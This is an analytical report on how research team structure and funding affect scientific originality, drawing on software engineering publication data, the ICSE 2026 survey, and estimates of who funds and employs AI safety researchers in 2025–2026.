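How a team divides its work may matter more than its size. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* found that people did less novel and less disruptive work in hierarchical teams. It measures hierarchy by the share of members who play leading roles, so a team of five with one leader scores 0.2 and a team in which everyone leads scores 1.

Yue and colleagues' concern is closer to hierarchy than to team size, since their funded laboratory has a manager at the top and staff who carry out the plan. But most papers do not state who led the work, so the researchers had to infer it. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021), which measures power by career length, found a curved relationship between hierarchy and citations in computer science and three of the other four fields it examined. It also found that as teams became more senior, the flatter ones had more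 impact.

Hierarchy also doesn't correspond closely to the two models of research. A hands-on professor who leads two students has a ratio of one third. Two postdocs who share the lead on a four-person paper have a ratio of one half, even if they work in a huge laboratory whose head does none of the research.

### From "small" to "hands-on"

All of these studies measure team size by the number of authors on a paper, which is weak evidence of how a laboratory works. A group of 50 people might publish mostly in teams of three, and those papers would all count as small-team research. A mathematician who does all their own work might be one of 12 authors on a paper. Author counts therefore can't supply the connection between team size and what the leader does that is missing from Yue and colleagues' argument.

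The *Nature* study came from a small, funded team. In *Small Teams Disrupt*, Wu recalls that the collaboration began when Evans mentioned that he and Wang were applying for a grant and could use another person. The University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* lists the study's funders as DARPA, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the National Science Foundation and the John Templeton Foundation. The first two are military research funders, as REST's main sponsors were.

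Few studies measure funding and disruption together. Most research on funding looks at citation counts, and the results vary by field. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) cites an Italian study in which a little money from contracts and consultancies was associated with more citations in engineering and the natural sciences, but too much was associated with fewer. In medicine, small amounts were associated with fewer citations and larger amounts with more. Large medical studies are expensive, so a small budget may produce a study too weak to be useful.

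The best direct evidence is an analysis in the 2017 version of the *Nature* study. Wu and colleagues compared at most about 408,000 papers that acknowledged money from any of five large public funders with 2.2 million unfunded papers from the same journals and years. Small teams with this funding were no more disruptive than large ones, and substantially less disruptive than unfunded teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers may be responsible, or that applicants write cautious proposals to suit them. A small team might also feel bound to carry out its proposal after a better idea comes along.

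If this is right, it supports Yue and colleagues more than the main result does, because it suggests that funding matters and small size alone is not enough. But funders may choose safer projects rather than make teams more cautious, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. The papers appeared between 2008 and 2012 and the citation data ended in 2014, so even the oldest had only about six years of citations, well short of the ten that Lin, Li and Wu later said small teams need. The funders were also large public agencies, so we can't infer from their grants what funding would do on terms as loose as DARPA gave Fielding, who was free to choose his own problem.

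### Small teams or a range of sizes

Wu and colleagues wanted science policy to support a range of team sizes, not to replace large teams with small ones. Evans told the University of Chicago that funders should behave like venture capitalists rather than big banks, backing many small and largely separate projects in the hope that a few succeed. But some research, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, needs an enormous collaboration, even if large teams are conservative.

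Wu and colleagues argue that small and large teams depend on each other. They followed 2,640 papers by teams of up to three people that had become famous after a long delay, and found that larger teams wrote a growing share of the papers citing them. This fits the idea that large teams take up work that small teams start. But teams were getting bigger throughout science, so the same trend could have appeared for any older paper.

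Funders have a more practical question, raised in a research report for the National Academies: with the same science on offer, when is it better to fund one team of 15 than three teams of five? Studies of disruption don't answer this because they compare papers without accounting for their cost. If a ten-author paper is about as disruptive as a two-author paper, the smaller team may well be better value wherever two people can do the work. But that depends on how much time each author spent, and large teams often include people who contributed very little.

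The evidence therefore supports funding a range of sizes more than it supports favouring small teams. Some problems need many people, and the measures disagree too much to justify committing a whole field to one size. None of the studies establishes what the proportions should be. The case for helping small teams is simpler if funders are already biased against them. *If you want creativity keep the team small*, a commentary on the *Nature* study, cites evidence that the National Science Foundation is more likely to fund larger teams than equally qualified smaller ones. Correcting that bias would make sense even if small teams were no more original than large ones.

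## Whether funded work is displacing hands-on work in software engineering

Small groups need protection only if something is pushing them out. Yue and colleagues believe this is happening, but nobody has counted how many software engineering groups follow the funded or hands-on model, now or in the past, so the evidence is indirect. Author lists have grown, researchers feel a lot of pressure to publish, and AI accounts for most of the field's recent growth. None of this shows that lead scientists have stopped doing research themselves.

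### The pressures that the essay blames

Yue and colleagues blame evaluation by grant income, topics chosen to suit funders, projects cut to fit conference deadlines, and the use of students as project staff. Apart from a few survey answers, they present no data from software engineering departments on any of these pressures.

The evidence that universities reward papers is stronger than the evidence that they reward grants. *How Software Engineering Research Overlooks Local Industry*, by three researchers working in Poland, reports that the government there awards points for papers, and that researchers need these points for funding and promotion. *Better Metrics for Ranking SE Researchers* (Mathew and Menzies, 2018) cites a survey in which academic hiring committees cared most about articles in prestigious venues and the citations they received. Pressure to publish could still favour the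 funded model, because a professor with productive staff publishes more. But it also pushes a researcher who works alone towards quick, safe papers, so an increase in such papers wouldn't show which model was spreading.

The claim about funders' priorities is plausible, but testing it would require knowing what junior faculty would study if they could choose freely. There is at least some testimony about short projects. *Be a Partner, not a Bystander in Software Engineering Practice* (Rahman and Shah, 2026) quotes a researcher who complains that grants lasting two or three years limit continuity.

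Yue and colleagues also say that the main conferences have become more competitive because acceptances have not kept up with submissions. ICSE submissions grew from 530 in 2016 to 1,150 in 2025 and 1,469 in 2026 (Wessel, Feitosa and Kochanthara, 2026, *The Competence Crisis*). But the three main conferences together published about twice as many research papers in 2025 as in 2018. The comparison is rough because these figures cover different years and conferences, but acceptances seem to have kept up better than Yue and colleagues suggest, at least until submissions jumped in 2026.

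The claim about students has the least support. Students would be the best people to ask, but the survey that Yue and colleagues quote was answered mostly by professors. Wessel and colleagues report that many respondents named mentoring as their main source of joy. This does not prove that they mentor well, since a professor can enjoy supervising students while giving them only project work.

### Authors per paper

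A 2014 study by J. M. Fernandes provides the longest record of team size, covering about 70,000 software engineering papers from 1971 to 2012. As Mathew and Menzies summarise it, the average paper gained about 0.40 authors per decade. Until 1980 most papers had a single author, but more than half of those published from 2000 to 2012 had three or four.

Mathew and Menzies also did their own count of 35,391 papers from 34 conferences and journals between 1992 and 2016. Single-author papers fell from 35% in 1993 to little more than 10% in 2015, and papers with two authors became about half as common. The hands-on researcher in the essay publishes mostly alone or with one or two coauthors, which has clearly become rarer.

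As in the studies of disruption, however, author counts don't reliably show how a group works. A big funded laboratory may publish mostly two-author papers, and four professors with no grant or staff may write a paper together.

Author lists have also grown in fields with very different habits. *ICAConfPubs* (2026), a dataset of papers from a communication research conference, shows that papers averaged roughly two authors or fewer before 2014 and more than two afterwards. Communication is a social science, where Yue and colleagues say the hands-on model prevails. The average has also risen in computer architecture, according to *Fifty Years of ISCA* (2023), a history of that field's main conference. Email, shared documents and more generous rules about credit could lengthen author lists in any field, even if the same people still raise the money.

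*Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) covers conference and workshop papers sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery between 1990 and 2012. The average number of authors per paper rose to 3.4 in 2012. The number of papers grew by 9.3% a year and the number of people writing them by 10.6%. Output per person fell when credit for each paper was divided equally among its authors, so computing was publishing more because it had more researchers.

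Blackburn and colleagues also mention that graduate student numbers in North American departments were growing faster than faculty numbers. This supports the essay better than author counts do, because more students per professor means bigger groups. But the data cover all of computing and end in 2014, and a professor with six students instead of four may still be doing research.

#### Looking for the money

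Many papers end by thanking their funders, so someone could count these acknowledgements over time. Kotti and colleagues looked for an empirical study of funding in software engineering and found none. They tried to estimate it from the numbers of publications and doctoral dissertations, since grants usually support both. They then compared software engineering with four older branches of engineering.

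| Field | Publications, 2010–2020 | Dissertations, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 56,679 | 55 |
| Civil engineering | 28,514 | 302 |
| Mechanical engineering | 23,969 | 2,018 |
| Electrical engineering | 22,851 | 1,861 |
| Chemical engineering | 3,138 | 1,147 |

Software engineering has the most publications and the fewest dissertations of the fields compared. By these counts, it produced about 1,000 papers for every dissertation, while chemical engineering produced fewer than three. The search must have missed most software engineering dissertations, perhaps because universities file them under computer science. Kotti and colleagues call the results inconclusive and recommend a proper study.

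Even a good count of acknowledgements would not show whether funded work is displacing hands-on work, because hands-on researchers have grants too. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026), an essay on how the field publishes, thanks European, Italian and Dutch public funders. Its statement of contributions lists only two people, and the one who raised the money also helped develop the idea and write the text. Contribution statements could provide a much better test. If the people who raise money increasingly do none of the investigation or writing, the funded model is spreading. Authors may overstate the contribution of the head of their laboratory, but the trend would still be informative.

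### The growth of AI papers

Saghi and colleagues provide the best recent data on what the field publishes. Their 2026 census covers 4,790 research papers from ICSE, FSE and ASE since 2018, excluding ASE's 2026 papers. Of these, 1,939 use or study AI as a central part of the work. The three conferences published an average of 448.8 papers a year in 2018–2022 and 671.3 in 2023–2025. Papers that use or study AI in this way account for 207.1 of the 222.5 additional papers a year, or 93.1% of the growth.

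The number of papers without AI rose slightly, by an average of 15.4 a year, so this figure doesn't mean that AI research drove out everything else. However, FSE published 37.6 fewer papers without AI each year and only 31.2 more with it. Across the three conferences, papers without AI declined in 12 of 21 problem areas. The broad area of requirements and design had 8.1 fewer papers without AI a year and only 4.9 more with it. Saghi and colleagues had no data on rejected papers, so they can't tell whether reviewers rejected this work or researchers stopped submitting it.

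Yue and colleagues complain about "X+Y" papers, which combine an existing technique with another technique or a standard task, such as a large language model with fault finding. The census seems to support them. Of the 1,318 AI papers from 2023 onwards, 92.6% address a problem that already appeared in the field's papers from 2018 to 2022. Only 90 pose a new problem, and at most one of those problems would exist without AI models. Over the whole period, 75% of AI papers adapt or extend an AI technique for a software engineering task.

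A paper on an old problem can still be original. Saghi and colleagues sorted papers into just 22 problem categories and judged whether the problem was new, not whether the solution was. A paper that introduced a way to repair every bug in a program automatically would count as revisiting program repair. They also warn that their category for adapting AI techniques includes both trivial uses of a model and work that draws heavily on knowledge of software. They did not work out how many papers without AI revisit old problems. If that share is also above 90%, which is plausible in a field more than 50 years old, the AI papers are no more conservative than the rest.

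The classification was approximate, since an AI model did it mostly from the papers' titles and abstracts. When two people independently classified 88 AI papers, they agreed on the problem category for only 66% of them. Nobody similarly checked the classification of problems as old or new. The 92.6% result is lopsided enough that some errors would not change the overall finding.

The more serious problem for the essay is that the census has no data on funding, staff or what lead scientists do. The timing suggests that the technology itself was the main cause of the growth in papers on large language models. Universities have rewarded grants and papers for decades, but these papers took off only when the models became useful. Software engineering researchers were bound to take an interest in a technology that writes code. Researchers in human-computer interaction have also taken it up. *How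 Software Engineering Research Overlooks Local Industry* argues that the AI papers meet a real need, since employers now require skill with AI.

It's also unclear whether AI helps funded or hands-on research more. A researcher working alone can test a language model on an old problem in a few weeks, without a laboratory or a large grant. But one respondent to the ICSE survey said computing costs keep researchers without industry partners from running large experiments.

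The share of AI papers in the census that mainly apply the technology fell from 82.1% in 2018–2022 to 72.4% from 2023 onwards, while the share that evaluate it or support its use rose from 14.3% to 22.9%. The number of application papers still grew, because there were far more AI papers overall. But the shift towards testing how well the tools work does not fit the idea of a slide into "X+Y" papers, since researchers interested only in easy publications would have less reason to do such testing.

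### The ICSE 2026 survey

Rahman and Shah report that the 280 people who answered the ICSE workshop's survey included 149 tenured professors and only 16 practitioners. Cusati and Brown (2026) report in *From Papers to Progress* that half were in Europe, a quarter in North America and 15% in Asia. Of the respondents, 44% had published at least 11 papers in the previous three years. People chose whether to take part, so those with strong complaints may have been more likely to answer.

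Yue and colleagues quote four answers that raise these concerns, but four answers can't show how common the concerns were. The survey asked several open questions, so there were well over a thousand possible answers to choose from, and a reader could pick four that point the other way. Some respondents praised the field's collaboration with companies, and some wanted more methodological rigour while others thought there was already too much. Even a careful count of the answers couldn't show that anything has changed, because they come from a single survey.

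Several groups of researchers have nevertheless counted them, which is more useful than selecting quotations. Rahman and Shah found that 73 respondents (26%) raised practical impact or relevance when asked what does not work in the field, and 26 raised it when asked what works. This fits the concern in the essay that research has lost touch with practice. But the respondents blamed many things, including a preference for novelty over usefulness and researchers' never having worked in industry, and both can be true of an academic who does hands-on work.

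Saghi and colleagues sorted the 233 answers about what does not work by main theme:

| Main theme | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Peer review and publication | 26.2% |
| Research agenda and relevance | 24.9% |
| Community and access | 16.7% |
| Incentives and metrics | 12.0% |
| Methodological rigour | 7.3% |
| AI | 6.4% |

These themes account for all but 6.5% of the answers, so at most 15 people can have had a lack or excess of funding as a separate main theme. Some answers on incentives may include complaints about grants. Saghi and colleagues also left out the question about stress, where grants would be most likely to come up, and used an AI model to code the answers. Even so, respondents seem to have worried much more about peer review than about professors becoming managers.

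Some respondents share the essay's dislike of shallow AI papers. One described the typical contribution as "we have thrown an LLM at a problem, and it mostly worked". When asked about the next generation, 22.1% mainly feared publication pressure and its effects on wellbeing, and 20.2% feared changes due to AI. Only about one answer in ten was mainly about skills and training.

### Whether action research has vanished

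Yue and colleagues' most specific evidence is their claim that action research, in which researchers work inside an organisation on one of its real problems, was popular a few decades ago but is now extinct.

Action research seems never to have been popular in software engineering. For *Action Research Can Swing the Balance in Experimental Software Engineering* (2013), dos Santos and Travassos searched nine journals and three conferences, including ICSE, from 1993 to June 2010. They found only 22 papers that could even loosely be called action research, and considered just 12 of those genuine. One of the 22 dated from 1993–1998, seven from 1999–2004 and 14 from 2005 onwards, so the method was becoming more common, though from almost nothing.

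ICSE published four of the 22 papers in about 17 years. If such papers appeared at random at that rate, the conference would go five years without one about a third of the time, and ten years about a tenth of the time. A long gap today would therefore be weak evidence that this kind of paper has died out. Allowing for ICSE's growth would make the evidence somewhat stronger, since a larger conference should have more papers of every kind.

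Dos Santos and Travassos also describe a study of their own, which shows that the method is demanding because researchers have to be on the project when the problem arises. They were working on a large web system for a foundation at their university when six new programmers joined from a city 200 kilometres away. The original team had never fully written down its rules for organising code, because its members could talk to each other. The two researchers used the cleanup of the new programmers' code to make these rules explicit, and studied how developers decide that code needs cleaning up.

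Among the papers that gave a duration, the average study took 21 months. This would fit within a typical three-year grant, so grants need not rule the method out. But it is a long time for a student or a junior professor to spend on what may be a single paper. Action research is also hard to teach in an ordinary course because it requires a working relationship with a company, as Dittrich, Bolmsten and Seidelin (2024) explain in *Action Research with Industrial Software Engineering*.

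More recent evidence is mixed. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (2021), a review of research on building systems that contain AI, found one action research study, compared with 59 case studies and 35 benchmarks. But *Guidelines for Conducting Action Research Studies in Software Engineering* (2025) describes the method as popular and still growing in popularity, though its author uses the method and may overestimate how common it is. Some researchers do still use it. For *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a researcher who was a consultant inside a company used its records of past software defects to develop a way of preventing new ones, then refined it over two rounds of use.

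Software engineering researchers therefore still do action research, though it may no longer appear in the main tracks of the three conferences. There seems to be no count for those tracks since 2010. Saghi and colleagues did not record research methods, but they have released their list of papers, so someone could search it for action research. A search might miss some studies, because dos Santos and Travassos found that some authors called case studies action research and others called action research a case study. Work with companies may also have moved to the conferences' separate industry tracks, which some survey respondents say their colleagues treat as second-class.

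If action research has declined, the funded model is only one possible reason. Yue and colleagues say that researchers prefer to mine online data because it is safer. Such studies are common enough that the designers of a framework of research methods, described in *A Disruptive Research Playbook for Studying Disruptive Innovations* (Storey and colleagues, 2024), had adapted it to account for them. But millions of software projects are now public and free to study, which makes this kind of research attractive even to a professor with no grant. Big laboratories probably like it because it produces papers reliably, and small ones because it's cheap.

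### Too little funding

Some evidence suggests that the field's problem is a shortage of money. Kotti and colleagues list a lack of funding among the main obstacles to practical impact. They point out that five large technology companies spent $149 billion on research and development in 2021, and that academics can't afford to work on many of the subjects that interest industry.

Yue and colleagues could still be right even if grants are scarce, because scarcity can make grants more important and lead professors to spend too much time pursuing them. Professors may spend more time on proposals when one in ten succeeds than when half do.

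Rahmandad and Vakili's model of hiring helps explain why the essay expects budget cuts to revive hands-on work. In their base case, staff are worth hiring if they are more than 20% as productive as the scientist. Half of that threshold comes from the time needed to raise the money, so if tougher competition doubled that time, the threshold would rise to 30%. A scientist whose students were 25% as productive would then do better to work alone.

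In the model, scientists can give up fundraising when it is no longer worth their time. A junior professor whose university expects grants can't easily do this, and may keep writing proposals that fail. Budget cuts could leave such a professor with no staff and little extra time for research. The cuts would also make it harder to pay for large experiments with AI models, which cost money even when a professor runs them alone.

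## Who pays for AI safety research and who carries it out

Kotti and colleagues looked for a study of how software engineering research is funded and found none. AI safety is a much younger field, but its grants are easier to trace because a few donors give most of them. AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is much harder to trace.

### From a few writers to a funded field

AI safety began with people who chose their own questions and had very little money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) implies that the field had about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2015. A reader who was around at the time objected that there were at most 30, and the author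 agreed that 50 was too high.

Larger donors then arrived. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had a foundation that worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell. This partnership led to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the field's main grantmaker. The frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, also hired their own safety researchers. Growth picked up around 2020, and of the 69 organisations and research groups in the head count's technical list, 53 date from 2021 or later. Of the two pioneers, the Oxford institute closed in 2024, and MIRI moved from technical research to advocacy in the same year.

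### Grants to outside researchers

The table shows mid-2026 estimates of what the main grantmakers gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The amounts cover training and policy work as well as research.

| Grantmaker | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
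| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information. Only rough annual figures are available for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table uses each fund's figure for both years. Coefficient's figure for 2025 includes only the grants it has made public. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and its figure for 2026 is double what it directed in the first half of the year.

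Some money is also counted twice, because these organisations fund each other. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. This has little effect on the overall picture, since removing Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot would raise Coefficient's share for 2026 only from 56% to 57%.

The forecasts for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation matter far more. If Longview gave only as much as it did in 2025 and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, Coefficient's share would rise to 80%. So it isn't yet clear that funding is becoming less concentrated.

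The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised at least $1 billion over a year. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, this covers disease research, jobs and other causes besides "AI resilience". The resilience programme includes biosecurity as well as what the foundation calls AI model safety, which consists of independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. The $250 million in the table is an estimate for the whole resilience programme, so the amount for safety research may be much smaller.

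#### The money from Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the sale could eventually lead to far more funding than these figures show. The company has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity. Canelakes (2026) calculated in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the fund, the pledges and the matching shares were worth about $144 billion at the price on 23 November. A little over 1% of that would equal the table's total for 2026.

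Very little of this money is available yet, and none of it is committed specifically to AI safety. The company has not announced when its fund will start paying out. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Those who then use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, can leave the money there for years. Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Canelakes notes that these pledges are not legally binding and that the founders have not decided who will receive the money. Charities that work on global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it.

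Money from outside the labs often comes from people who own or have owned part of one. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, and gifts from Anthropic's staff will depend on Anthropic's. A fall in AI share prices could therefore reduce the wealth of several apparently separate funders at once.

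### What the labs spend on their own staff

There seems to be no published total for frontier labs' spending on safety research. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests heavily in such work, but "heavily" is not an amount we can compare with the size of a grant.

Estimating the labs' spending on safety research requires knowing how many safety researchers they have and what each one costs. The 2025 head count was 90 at four labs. Two sets of assumptions, neither of them absurd, give different totals. If there were 90 researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, the labs would be spending $90 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient gave. If there were 300 at $2 million each, the labs would have spent $600 million in 2025, more than all the listed grantmakers combined.

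It's also hard to decide what to count as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably assign the cost to either purpose.

The labs' support for outsiders is easier to measure. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund. Anthropic gives each participant in its fellowship programme about $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, computing for 200 fellows over four months would cost $12 million, not counting stipends and mentors' time. These sums are small for companies of this size, but each is comparable to Schmidt Sciences' annual spending on AI safety.

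### Governments and universities

The most visible public programme is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, does its own research and funds research by others. The government plans to give it another £120 million (about $161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Not all of this money is for research, since much of the institute's work is testing models before release.

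The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a public programme with substantial private support. In 2025 the project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average was about £450,000 per project. Recipients can get cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers. About a fifth of the money came from OpenAI, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several foundations and government bodies in Canada and Australia.

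Applicants write their own proposals within boundaries set by the institute. Its *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. This leaves applicants far more freedom than an order for a particular tool. An older British scheme focused instead on how to protect infrastructure and services such as healthcare and financial markets. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

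Public money can be hard to plan around. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The UK AI Security Institute now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A small group that had put off looking for money elsewhere could run short of funds.

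American and European public funding looks smaller, at least for research by outsiders. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy announced a joint $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn. In July 2025, a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project, the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about ten people in the 2025 head count. The European AI Office had about 50, but it is mainly a regulator.

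Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mainly funds academics. Its 2025 safety programme gave about $10 million to 27 projects, an average of around $370,000 each. These grants are similar in size to the ordinary computing grants that American professors already apply for. Coefficient's public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, although this figure includes grants to both individuals and whole organisations.

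### Who employs the researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects, up from 100. Sorting the technical list by employer gives the following:

| Employer | Technical staff, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% |
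| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and individuals | 332 | 55% |

The lab figure consists of 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. It is probably too low. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and made what he calls an intuitive guess. He says he may have missed staff who work on safety only part of the time, and one reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40. Even if the labs had three times as many people as he counted, they would employ only about a third of the total.

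There seems to be no similar count for 2026, but the old figures are out of date. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship programme since early 2025, and over 35% of past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at the company. If that rate applied to all 200, Anthropic would have gained about 70 safety researchers through the programme. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, twice the number in the 2025 list.

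#### Conference papers

Publications suggest that the head count also misses many academics. Researchers used an AI model to classify the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, and found 2,328 on AI safety. The annual number rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, although the 2026 count covers only two of the three conferences.

Only about 600 of the papers had a confirmed link to any of the specialist safety organisations, programmes and funders that the researchers looked for. In 2026, about 16% of papers had such a link. Most of the growth in papers therefore came from people outside the specialist organisations, presumably largely university researchers with ordinary academic funding.

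Google DeepMind staff helped write 107 of these papers, or just under 5%. OpenAI staff helped write 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers, and others led the rest. MATS, a fellowship programme, led 48, more than any other organisation on the list. These figures are for individual organisations, and nobody has sorted all the papers by type of employer.

Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5% of the total, which is surprisingly few for a funder that supplies most of the grant money. Some of its grants pay for policy work, training and reports that never go to a conference, and the search may have missed some acknowledgments. The classification is also broader than the field's usual definition of AI safety. It includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), and many people who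 study that topic would not call themselves AI safety researchers.

Conference papers are also a poor record of what the specialist organisations do. Only nine of the classified papers are on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators. Much of that research appears in reports and blog posts. So the numbers don't measure how much the labs contribute to the field as a whole, but they show that a professor can work on AI safety without depending on Coefficient.

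### Fellowships

Most newcomers to the specialist organisations now arrive through fellowships, which are short, paid research placements with a mentor. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026, at least three times the number of full-time technical researchers in the 2025 count.

MATS is among the best-known fellowship programmes. Its autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and another $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026). The mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. With three cohorts a year, that could mean about 360 fellows annually. Coefficient is a major funder of the programme.

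Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship programme. The company's researchers pitch projects, and the fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. The projects have to fit the company's research priorities and are meant to produce a public result, such as a paper. Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

Fellowships fall somewhere between the project staffing that Yue and colleagues worry about and the apprenticeship they prefer. MATS has almost one mentor per fellow, so it offers the sort of attention an apprentice would get. Fellows also have some choice of project, and the work appears under their own names.

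In a fellowship, the mentor has usually thought of the question already. A doctoral student has years to pursue a bad idea, learn why it is bad and find a better one, whereas a fellow with ten weeks needs to start on something that will work. Fellowships therefore seem to train people to carry out research, with much less practice in choosing what to study. Anthropic's programme also serves as an extended job interview, since the company hires many of its fellows.

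Some fellows evidently learn to set their own direction. By MATS's own count, about 10% of participants from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organisation, and about 80% went on to work in the field. These results can't all be credited to the programme, because many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and people selected that strictly might have done well anyway.

Rahmandad and Vakili's model of hiring helps explain why so many researchers agree to be mentors. A fellowship raises the money, so the mentor doesn't have to. In their base case, this means a newcomer is worth taking on at 10% of the mentor's productivity instead of 20%. A mentor with one fellow can also spend most of the week doing research, so fellowships let hands-on researchers get help without becoming managers.

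The supply of mentors is the limiting factor. Training programmes produce junior researchers faster than the field produces senior ones to supervise them, so employers choose people who already need little guidance. If each mentor had to take five fellows, the arrangement would look much more like project staffing.

### How the main kinds of organisation compare

| Organisation | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who does the work | Access to frontier models |
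|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team at a frontier lab | The company | Researchers, within company priorities | Employees | Direct, including unreleased models |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The institute | Civil servants with technical skills | Priority access |
| Nonprofit research organisation | Mostly grantmakers | Its leaders | Its staff, sometimes including the leaders | Usually public models, sometimes more by agreement |
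| University group | Universities, public bodies and foundations | The professor, within the terms of any grant | Students, postdocs and often the professor | Usually public models |
| Fellowship | Grantmakers or a lab | Mentors propose, and fellows choose | Fellows, with a mentor | Often depends on the mentor's employer |
| Independent researcher | Small grants or savings | The researcher | The researcher | Usually public models |

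These are typical arrangements, with many exceptions. The table can't show how many lead scientists still do research themselves, because nobody seems to have collected that information for AI safety or software engineering.

The biggest difference between AI safety research and software engineering research, where anyone can study the many large systems whose code is public, is access. The most capable AI models are private, so researchers who want to inspect their inner workings or training generally need to work for the company that made them or get its permission. Even the UK AI Security Institute, which does not need the companies' money, relies on their cooperation for early access to new models.

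Collaboration makes the divide between labs and outside researchers less rigid. When a lab researcher mentors a fellow or joins a university project, their collaborators gain some of the lab's knowledge, even if they don't get access to its model. Models with downloadable weights also let outsiders do experiments that need full access, though the best of these models are some months behind the leading private ones.

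### Concentrated funding and the funded model

A field can easily have concentrated funding without the funded model, or the reverse, because concentration depends on whether a few organisations supply most of the money, while the funded model depends on how lead scientists spend their time.

The number of funders doesn't determine whether researchers do the work themselves. If a single grantmaker gives 500 researchers $200,000 each and none of them hires anyone, all the funding comes from one source, yet every researcher is hands-on. A biologist with 50 staff may have grants from ten agencies, but the laboratory still follows the funded model.

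Some AI safety funding goes to individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund has historically made 100 to 200 grants a year, each worth $5,000 to $200,000, with many going to individuals. Coefficient also pays for people to study independently or change careers, and aims to decide on those applications within six weeks.

Coefficient has also made much larger grants. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the organisation's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. It is more than four times the total the Alignment Project awarded to over 60 projects.

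According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is the only funder so far. Resolution wants a large group of researchers with plenty of computing power because it thinks small nonprofits and universities work too slowly to keep up with the labs. It will probably need managers, which brings it closer to the funded model, but the grant doesn't prevent its leaders from doing research.

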